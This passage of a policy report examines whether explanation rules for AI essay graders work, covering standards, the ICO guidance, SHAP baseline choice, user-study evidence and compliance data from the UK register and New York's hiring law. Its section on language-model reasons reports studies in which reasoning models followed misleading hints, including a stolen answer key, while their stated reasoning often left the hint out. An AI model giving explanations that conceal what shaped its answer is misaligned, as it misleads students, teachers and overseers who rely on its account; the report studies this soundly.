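The auditor doesn't have to check how a system marks essays, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one grader's explanations of its marks are accurate and the other's are fabricated. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, and the company can omit some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies. This should make audits more consistent, but they still assess how a company manages AI.

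The certificate has some value, because a company with a working complaints procedure is more likely to notice if its AI grader marks language learners too low. Only test results can show whether the grader does so.

### The UK guidance on explaining decisions

The UK data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute took a different approach in their 2020 guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It describes how an organisation can prepare explanations for the people affected by its decisions, and distinguishes six types. For the essay, they would be:

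- **Rationale:** why it got 50.
- **Responsibility:** who built the grader, who checked the mark and whom to ask for a review.
- **Data:** which essays trained the grader, and which information about this student it used.
- **Fairness:** what the supplier and the school did to prevent biased marks.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the grader is.
- **Impact:** how the mark could affect the student, and how the school considered this.

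This list is better than most because five of its six types don't require anyone to trace the model's reasoning. For example, a school that uses an opaque AI grader can still name the person who checked the mark.

The procedure has six tasks. The organisation first decides which types of explanation matter most for the setting and the stakes. It then collects and prepares data with explanation in mind, and builds the system so that staff can extract the information they need. Next, it translates the reasons for the model's output into plain language and trains the people who will use that output. Finally, it decides how to present the explanation, for example with a short summary first and more detail on request.

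The ICO's *Policies and procedures*, part of its guidance, lists 13 areas for an organisation's internal rules. It recommends recording each explanation given to an individual, for instance with a reference number, a time stamp and a link, and keeping an audit trail. An auditor could then pick 50 marks at random and check that each has a recorded explanation, though this would not show that any of the explanations was true. The ICO also says that an organisation that buys a system remains responsible for ensuring that the vendor has taken the necessary steps, so a school can't leave explanations entirely to its supplier.

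The guidance is still online, but it is not a binding code. According to a notice on the page, all the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force, but the notice doesn't mention a revision of the guidance. The six types and six tasks are as useful as before, but schools should check the legal passages against the current law because the Act rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

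### Presumption of conformity and the missing standards

European standards can have a legal effect that the documents above lack. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, states that systems developed in accordance with a harmonised standard have a presumption of conformity. In practice, a regulator who thinks that an AI grader built to such a standard breaks the law has to show why. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

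A standard on transparency matters especially in education, because providers of high-risk educational systems assess their own conformity, with no outside testing body. Without one, a provider decides both what "sufficiently transparent" means and whether its own grading system qualifies.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. It updated the request in 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, whereas slides in the Council of the European Union's files give August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since the slides scheduled the first mature drafts for late 2025, but most of the standards missed that date too. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027.

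In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary shortcut that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if it does well enough at the public enquiry stage, and leave any comments for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a good objection might not change the version that companies follow first.

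The first harmonised standard is EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management standard. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It is more closely tied to the law than the ISO standard because "quality" here means compliance with the whole AI Act, as Adam Leon Smith pointed out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft. ANEC, a consumer organisation that contributed to the standard, expects it to strengthen safeguards against unfair or misleading AI (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

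The Estonian standards body EVS links EN 18286 especially to Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. The standard doesn't define how transparent an AI grader has to be under Article 13. So a supplier could truthfully advertise that it follows a harmonised AI Act standard even if nobody has tested whether its grader's explanations are good.

prEN 18229-2, on transparency, should fill this gap. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It was still in development in July 2026 and seems to be behind the related documents on logging and human oversight. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and the German enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*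 (2026). There is no sign yet of an enquiry on transparency. The committee has also separated transparency from human oversight since March 2026, when ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, still listed them in a single document.

The drafting process has itself attracted complaints about transparency. Correspondence published by the European Ombudsman shows that a complainant questioned which openness rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and how diverse the committee's experts are. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case record attached to a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still asked the Commission for improvements. Cost is another barrier, because DIN charges at least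 €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, and few parents or teachers would pay that to comment on it.

If standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. In October 2026, it proposed to clarify when it may use them and to set firmer deadlines (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). That would help with delay, but the Commission's drafters would find it just as hard to decide what counts as a good explanation.

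### Whether it is too early to standardise explainability

Those who think it is too early for a standard can point to the standards bodies' own choices. NIST published principles without measures, ISO settled for a technical specification and IEEE for a guide. A premature standard could also do harm. If it required every mark to come with a list of the five most important features, suppliers would produce the lists whether or not they accurately reflected how the system reached the mark or any student could use them. If meeting the standard also created a presumption of conformity, the lists would protect suppliers legally, which would be worse than having no standard.

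The case for setting a standard now is that suppliers are already selling AI graders, and without a standard each supplier chooses its own test. Committees could start with requirements that don't depend on any explanation method, such as a named contact or a record of every mark.

Sceptics are probably right to doubt that a general test could show whether an opaque model's explanations are faithful. Their argument is much weaker against narrow tests of specific claims. For example, if an AI grader's feedback states that more evidence would add five points to a student's score, a tester can check that today without settling what explainability means.

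## Whether explanations can be accurate and useful

The third premise is that suppliers can meet the requirement to explain a mark, by producing an explanation that reports what drove the mark and helps the person who receives it. In *XAI as compliance and design strategy for automated grading systems*, Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) also ask that both users and the people affected be able to understand, trace and challenge the output. How far an automated grader can meet these demands depends largely on the kind of model it uses.

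### Readable models and post-hoc methods

Some models are readable by design. A short list of if-then rules is one example, and a points system that adds fixed marks for each thing an essay contains is another. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is also readable. It multiplies each fact about a pupil by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the prediction and see what would change it. The explanation can't misreport the model, because it is the model. (A sum with 400 terms is readable only in principle.)

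Neural networks need post-hoc explanations, which come in two main types. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output.

LIME, a popular attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a pupil's record and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. SHAP, the main alternative, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

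### One mark, several correct explanations

An invented grader is small enough to check by hand:

$$\text{score} = 40 + 20LV + 10V$$

$L$ is 1 for a long essay and 0 for a short one. $V$ is 1 if the essay uses rare vocabulary and 0 if it doesn't. Our student wrote a short essay with rare vocabulary, so $L=0$, $V=1$ and the score is 50.

Nobody can remove an essay's length to see what it contributed, because every essay has some length. SHAP therefore compares the student's essay with a baseline, which is a reference essay or a collection of them. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the score of an imaginary essay that has the student's values for the features in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

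$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $n$ is the number of features. The square bracket contains the change in score when feature $i$ switches from the baseline's value to the student's. That change can depend on which other features have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the student's score and the baseline's.

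Suppose the baseline is a short essay with plain vocabulary, which scores 40. The student's essay is just as short, so length contributes nothing, and its rare vocabulary adds 10 marks. If the baseline is instead a long essay with rare vocabulary, which scores 70, vocabulary contributes nothing because it is the same in both, and the student's shorter length takes away 20 marks.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Length | Vocabulary |
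|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain vocabulary | 40 | 0 | +10 |
| Long, rare vocabulary | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Long, plain vocabulary | 40 | −10 | +20 |
| An equal mix of the first two | 55 | −10 | +5 |

All four rows are correct Shapley explanations of the same score of 50. A student who read the first row would probably not change the essay's length, although a longer essay would have scored 70. If a rule requires the supplier to state each feature's contribution but doesn't specify a baseline, the supplier can choose the baseline that gives the explanation it prefers. A supplier whose grader was known for rewarding padding would have good reason to choose the first row.

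The counterfactual "A longer essay with the same vocabulary would have scored 70" needs no baseline. In this example, lengthening the essay is also the only single change that raises the score. With a real grader, there might be dozens of such changes for the supplier to choose from.

Real models also have too many inputs to evaluate the formula exactly by going through every set. In one of the online courses described below, a model used 42 features for each of ten weeks, or 420 inputs. These form about $10^{126}$ possible sets, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

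### Five methods applied to the same students

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, tested how much the choice of explanation method matters. They trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. The inputs described students' behaviour, such as how much of a week's video they watched and how long they spent on problems. They picked 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed, and explained the same predictions with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two counterfactual methods, DiCE and CEM.

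The five methods overlapped somewhat on which features mattered most. In a course on digital signal processing, their top-five lists contained 13 different features, out of a possible 25. But LIME ranked only behaviour in the second half of the course as important, whereas CEM also included behaviour in the first week, such as the share of videos watched. A lecturer who trusted CEM might rewrite the opening lessons, while one who trusted LIME might offer extra help later.

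Swamy and colleagues then compared importance scores across the five courses. The scores clustered by method and not by course, so the content of an explanation depended more on which software produced it than on which course it was about. The two versions of SHAP nearly agreed, and DiCE came fairly close to them. LIME differed most from the rest.

They also looked for independent evidence of which method was right. The signal processing course had a known structure, in which week 5 built on week 4, and week 9 on weeks 5 and 6. When the model predicted a student's result on the week 5 assignment, all three methods in this test gave some weight to behaviour in week 4. For week 9, LIME missed the earlier weeks, and the other two methods gave them only slight weight. This check is useful but can't establish which method was right, because the model may have predicted week 9 from recent behaviour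 alone. In that case, an explanation that ignored weeks 5 and 6 would be faithful to the model.

As the invented grader shows, two explanations can differ without either being false. The results are still a problem for a rule that requires only "an explanation", because the student and the supplier could each produce a different one and have no way to decide between them.

### When the explainer has something to lose

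*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates situations where everyone wants the same thing from those where interests conflict. A developer debugging a grader wants to find its faults and can try several explanation methods to do so. When a university rejects an applicant, their interests may conflict because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

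The provider in such a dispute controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter with standard datasets, none of them educational:

- Two models for a diabetes dataset agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP could still give different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.
- A credit dataset with 20 features yielded more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. In a test with two models that had reached the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other.
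- One model classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy. Its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels.

The tumour example is the most worrying for schools. A teacher who sees a neat chart of what influenced a mark will tend to assume that the model learned something about essays, but the chart might look much the same if the model had learned nothing about them.

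Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal duties of this kind. They argue that if an examiner can query the model, the examiner should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. Their argument is convincing for a regulator looking for bias, who needs to examine many marks anyway. Direct testing helps an individual student less, because she can't run the grader on 1,000 essays, and even if she knew the error rate was low, she wouldn't know whether her own mark was wrong.

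A partial remedy would be a rule that fixes the method, its settings and the baseline in advance. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, as a pass mark is, but the supplier could no longer adjust it to suit a particular complaint. The supplier would still control the model, so some room for manipulation would remain.

Much educational software is used in settings where people's interests mostly align. For example, both the supplier of a practice tool and the teacher usually want its feedback to help. Interests diverge as the stakes rise, which is also when the law is most likely to require an explanation.

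### The reasons language models give

A grader built on a language model can write its own explanations, which are usually much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. Researchers test whether such explanations are true by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Most have weights that anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model itself had chosen it before, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. Across 41,832 runs, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and in those cases the hint had very probably influenced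 them.

A separate language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not reliably better. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was their own supposed earlier answer.

If an AI grader sees last term's mark of 48 next to the new essay, that mark resembles the earlier-answer hint, which the models were least likely to report using. The comparison is loose because Young tested multiple-choice questions, not essays. But any supplier could test for the effect by changing last term's mark, leaving the essay the same, and checking whether the new mark changes and whether the explanation mentions the old one.

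It also matters which text the student sees. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some of these omissions may just reflect brevity, since the prompt only asked the models to select an answer, but a school product might still show students only the final text.

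The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12 models, scored 74.8% here but 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. The tests still show that written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful. The steps the model wrote down may really have led to its answer, in which case the explanation is incomplete but not false. This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a general measure of faithfulness. But an incomplete explanation can be just as harmful as a false one to a student who wants to contest a mark, because it may leave out the very influence they could object to.

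Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared SHAP with selections written by language models, on a task closer to essay marking. Experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in 15-minute stretches of primary maths lessons on a scale from 1 to 7. Eight smaller models, trained on 4,775 transcripts, and nine general language models, prompted with examples, then rated another 1,230 transcripts. SHAP identified the ten sentences that most influenced each smaller model, and each language model listed ten as the most influential. The researchers deleted the listed sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript. A large change in the score would suggest that the model had relied on those sentences.

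Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP was substantially more faithful, but their figures are less clear-cut. Deleting all ten sentences lowered the average score by 0.05 to 0.33 points for the smaller models with SHAP, and by 0.03 to 0.39 points for the language models with their own lists, so the largest effect came from a language model's own choices. They also swapped the lists and found that sentences chosen by language models barely affected the smaller models. But this mostly shows that the two kinds of model rely on different sentences, not that either list is wrong about its own model.

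The scores were also poor. The best model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as if it had given every lesson the median rating. Even a faithful explanation of such a score would only show how the model reached something close to a guess.

### Feeling informed and judging better

Even a true explanation may not help anyone make a better decision. Teachers in particular need explanations that help them accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. An explanation that persuades them to accept both more often doesn't help them tell the two apart.

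*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read tutors' praise for students and judged whether it was effective, which mainly meant that it praised effort rather than talent. In some rounds they worked alone. In others they saw a verdict from GPT-4, either by itself or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. Each round had 20 items, and the researchers made sure the AI was wrong about four of them. The table averages the results for the two groups.

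| What participants saw | Correct overall | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| Verdict only | 72% | 71% | 17% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 14% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 73% | 72% | 15% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 75% | 78% | 12% |

Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. People avoided 29% of its errors when they saw the verdict alone and 23% when they also saw reasons. The increase in over-reliance and the fall in under-reliance were both statistically significant, but the small gains in accuracy from adding explanations were not. Highlighting had no significant effect on reliance. Both kinds of explanation slowed decisions, which took about 10 to 12 seconds with written reasons instead of 6 or 7.

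This trade is worthwhile only if the AI is accurate enough. Adding written reasons to the AI's verdict prevented about 3.4 mistakes per 100 correct verdicts and caused about 6.6 per 100 wrong ones. If those rates held elsewhere, written reasons would make decisions worse whenever the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. This is a rough calculation from noisy data, but it shows why a school needs to know an AI grader's error rate before it can tell whether the explanations will help.

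The trained tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the other participants did, but also more of its correct ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall, at 71% against 75%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, but the researchers had fixed that figure in advance. A school would have to test its own AI to learn the equivalent figure, so this result doesn't show that humans should step aside. The researchers also made the AI right about the first five items in every round, which may have encouraged people to trust it. The results may differ for essays, which take much longer to judge.

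This is discouraging for the kind of supervision the AI Act envisages, in which the teacher is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. The explanation that people would probably find most natural made them worse at catching mistakes.

Studies that ask people which explanations they trust don't measure whether those explanations are accurate. In *Trusting the Explainers* (2022), educators saw explanations from LIME, SHAP and a control method, in shuffled order and without the methods' names. The control is a good idea because, with only two methods, a preference for SHAP might only mean that it was the less bad option. But a lecturer may find an explanation convincing just because it matches their own theory of why students fail.

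Similar examples may be more useful than stated reasons. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which non-experts classified items with an AI's help. In both, similar examples were the only type of explanation that improved their accuracy. The tasks were unrelated to schools, but an AI grader could show the teacher two similar essays that experienced markers had scored. The teacher could then compare the essays directly without having to trust the model's explanation of its own score.

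None of these studies measured whether explanations helped students learn more or win justified appeals. A tool could plausibly help with one and not the other. For example, the comment "Your second argument needs evidence" may be excellent teaching even if the missing evidence didn't affect the mark, but it would then be a misleading basis for an appeal.

### What eight practitioners said

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025 about applying the AI Act's rules on interpretable outputs and human oversight. The experts held legal, compliance and technical roles, and seven of the eight worked in the private sector.

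They found it difficult to apply rules that don't define "transparent" or "interpretable". One consultant said that every stakeholder understands explainability differently. The head of an AI training company said that tools like SHAP "are too technical for most end-users", and others said that few companies had staff who could use such tools properly. Several expected firms to respond with box-ticking, and a legal expert foresaw "superficial explanations just to meet regulations".

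The experts wanted rules for each sector, explicit standards, and supervised trials in which companies could test their approach before being held to it. A rule for schools could, for example, name the baseline for every attribution. Dhaini and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of exam-monitoring software, which illustrated how a supplier could provide transparency and human oversight even if the model's decisions were not themselves interpretable.

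Only eight of the 50 people the researchers approached took part, and the interviews were not about education. The interviews are better evidence of what problems practitioners run into than of how common those problems are. The fear of box-ticking is a prediction, since the main duties on high-risk systems did not yet apply.

Two of the experts said that making a model more interpretable makes it less accurate, and one called this "a fundamental trade-off". If they are right, a school that wants a grading model it can understand has to accept less accurate marking.

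### How far simple models and rubrics help

Many researchers reply that the trade-off is often small or absent, so schools should use readable models and avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. Data from the online courses partly support this. Before training their neural networks, Swamy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to students' grades from the first two weeks and set aside everyone it gave more than a 99% chance of failing. This reduced the data from 75,992 students to 19,805, so a readable model with two inputs was enough for about three-quarters of the students.

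For the rest, the type of neural network they chose beat the traditional methods by an average of 26.8% in balanced accuracy, a measure that weights the passing and failing groups equally. So readable models did well on students who had all but left, but worse on those whose result was still in doubt, for whom tutors would probably most want a prediction. A less accurate model that a tutor can correct might still lead to better decisions, but the researchers didn't test this.

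Attributions need a baseline even when the model is readable. The invented grader is completely readable and still produced four different attributions. Readability helps because the student can see the formula and use it to check every attribution. She would also notice that length earns marks only when the vocabulary is rare, which none of the four attributions shows.

When teachers mark with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, the baseline is by convention a perfect score, so "2 out of 5 for evidence" means that the essay lost three marks. If the total is a plain sum, a mark on one criterion adds the same amount whatever the marks on the others. The short-answer scorer by Kim and colleagues has a similar advantage, because a reader can follow every step from the labels to the score.

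But this works only if the points for evidence depend on evidence. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 fairly small language models as they scored answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students. They damaged good answers on one criterion at a time, for instance by adding only grammatical errors. By comparing a model's internal activity on the original and damaged versions, they found a pattern associated with each criterion. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model scored a damaged answer.

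If the model treated grammar as a separate criterion, strengthening the grammar pattern should raise the score of an answer with bad grammar more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern would. Strengthening the matching pattern raised the score by only 0.0074 points more, less than 2% of the effect. The result was much the same for the seven models that agreed best with human markers. The patterns all seemed to change a single general judgment of quality, even though the criteria were partly distinct inside the model.

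These were base models, without the extra training that commercial graders usually get, so the finding may not apply to the products schools buy. Human markers also let a good overall impression influence their scores on separate criteria, and the models may have learned this from people. Even so, a language model that gives a score for each of five rubric criteria may not have judged each one separately.

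Some test providers prevent this by design. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test measures parts of writing ability separately, and a feature rated by a language model can affect the score only through the part it belongs to. The rating may be opaque, but the provider can measure how much each part contributed to the score.

The case for readable scoring is strongest where an answer's content can be listed in advance, as in a short factual question, or where each component of the score measures a different skill. It is weaker for a long essay whose quality depends on how the parts fit together, and weakest when one language model assigns all the points. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this in disputes.

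A school can check a rubric-based grader without seeing inside it. For example, a teacher could take 20 good essays, add spelling mistakes and change nothing else. If the marks for evidence fall too, those marks don't measure evidence as the rubric defines it.

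## Evidence on whether organisations comply

The fourth premise is that organisations comply with the requirements that bind them. Nobody can test this yet for the EU's high-risk duties, which start in December 2027. But researchers and auditors have tested it for transparency rules that bind other organisations, mainly British government departments and New York employers. Their results give some idea of what to expect from schools and their suppliers.

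### What would show that a rule changed anything

Suppose a region requires its schools to give students a written reason for every mark that software produces. Researchers could look for an effect in several ways. The figures in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A count of policies | 80% of schools have a policy on explaining marks | Whether anyone gives reasons |
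| An audit | 60 of 100 sampled marks came with a reason | Whether schools already did this before the rule |
| A before-and-after comparison | The figure was 20 of 100 before the rule | Whether it would have risen anyway |
| A comparison with a region that has no such rule | There, the figure rose from 20 to 50 | Whether the two regions differed in other ways |

The share of marks given with reasons rose by 40 percentage points in the region with the rule and by 30 in the region without it, so the rule probably added about 10 points. Counting policies alone could have led to an overestimate of the rule's effect.

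A count of policies is the weakest evidence of compliance because a school can adopt a policy quickly without changing anything else. It may copy a template or write down what its teachers already do. Schools with a policy may also be more likely to answer a survey about policies. A low count is more informative, since a school with no written rule on explaining marks probably doesn't explain them consistently.

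### The UK's register of algorithms

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies use this template to describe an algorithmic tool, including its purpose, its data and how staff use the output. The completed records go into a public register. Taking part was voluntary until the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) then set out which bodies and tools the duty covers.

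The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Of these, 53 were less than a year old, which leaves about six from the first two and a half years. The total was 125 in spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and 155 in late November, according to GOV.UK's *Document type* page.

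Departments were also adopting more AI during this period, so some of the growth might have happened without the duty. Organisations outside central government offer a rough comparison, because the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages them to publish records. The register's page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists most of the large ministries but only nine councils, although England alone has more than 300. Councils use AI too, so the duty probably explains much of the difference, though ministries are larger and may simply have more tools to report. This is the best evidence here that a rule can increase disclosure.

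It is harder to tell how complete the register is. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. That excludes any tools they had overlooked or adopted after March, and the target did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments. In February 2026, a minister still described the duty as a "phased mandatory rollout" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

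The duty also covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Education* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer about the AI products the department was developing, including a tool for managing records. An internal tool of that kind might never need an entry.

### What the Department for Education disclosed

One of the Department for Education's records shows how much a register can reveal. The Department for Education's *Attendance reports using similar schools* describes a tool that compares each school's attendance with that of 20 similar schools. A machine-learning model first predicts every pupil's attendance from facts about the pupil and the school. The department doesn't use the predictions themselves. It uses the model to find out which facts matter most for attendance, adds other factors known to be important,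 and gives each factor $k$ a weight $w_k$. The distance between schools $A$ and $B$ is then

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k})^2}$$

where $x_{A,k}$ is school $A$'s value for factor $k$. The 20 schools with the smallest distances are the "similar schools".

The record also gives the name of the outside company that helped prepare the data, the number of pupils covered (1,842,703) and the model's average error (about five percentage points). It lists the sensitive information involved, such as whether a child has a protection plan. Very few suppliers of essay graders publish this kind of information.

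A head teacher might still struggle to use the record. A school might learn that its attendance of 87.5% was higher than that of 12 of its 20 similar schools, but the department doesn't tell it which schools those are. The record doesn't give the weights either, so the head can't work out the list or check whether the comparison is fair, even though the department has complied in detail with a transparency rule. The department may have a good reason for withholding the names, such as avoiding an unofficial league table.

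The record came out on 27 November 2025 and describes reports for the 2024/25 school year, so schools apparently received the reports before the public could read how they worked.

Other records describe tools further from the classroom. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft replies to the public. Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool* helps England's school inspectors summarise survey responses and look for safeguarding concerns.

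Journalists have used the register. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* drew on published plans to report that AI could soon draft up to 80% of the department's replies. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the government, found that the members of the public who took part wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but expected experts such as journalists and researchers to examine it for them. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results.

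The register's list of organisations includes no schools, colleges or universities. A register could work for schools if the supplier completed one record per product and each school added a few lines on how it uses the output.

Canada requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places an automated decision system on one of four levels of impact. At the higher levels, people who are refused a benefit or service with the system's help should get a meaningful explanation. The published assessments show which departments complied, but not how many other systems should have been assessed. The rule doesn't cover schools, which are the provinces' responsibility, though a province could apply a similar rule to marks.

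### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to select people for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies to the organisation that uses the tool rather than the company that makes it, much as a duty on schools would.

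For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The employers were a random sample, drawn mainly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit, and 13 (3%) had published a notice to applicants.

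These figures don't give a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 5% if all of them did, and 100% if only the 18 that published audits did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

The uncertainty comes from the law's definition. The law covers a tool if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. It could therefore cover only one of two firms that use identical software, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Of 26 firms that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that wouldn't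 show up in a count of audits.

A better measure of compliance looks only at the 20 employers that had published an audit or a notice, since they probably regarded themselves as covered. Of these, 11 had published both. This measure is still imperfect, because some firms publish an audit out of caution and others may send the notice by email.

The published audits probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. They report each group's impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. But in a related study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below this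 threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

Even the students, who had been trained to look for these documents, clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search and often found nothing. None of the 13 different audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

More recent evidence is also mixed. The law did make new information public, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. But in December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the responsible agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. *NYC Local Law 144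 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that in a review of 32 companies, the agency found one possible violation and the state's auditors found 17.

A similar problem affects the city's own use of AI, because the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes a city spokesperson who was pleased that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Reporting has improved only if the number listed has grown faster than the number in use.

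The EU's AI Act partly addresses null compliance by requiring companies to register systems they claim are exempt, which puts the claim on record. But a company that decides its product doesn't fall under any listed use doesn't have to register it, so outsiders can't tell whether that decision was right.

### Disclosure by the companies behind the models

Many educational products run on a general model from another company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by academic researchers, has scored the developers of such models since October 2023. The first edition checked public information about ten companies against 100 indicators on topics such as the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Companies could dispute their scores before publication.

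The index is voluntary. For the second edition, in May 2024, 14 companies prepared reports, and some disclosed information they had never published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the addition of less open companies. Still, the results suggest that pressure on a company's reputation can increase disclosure without sustaining the increase.

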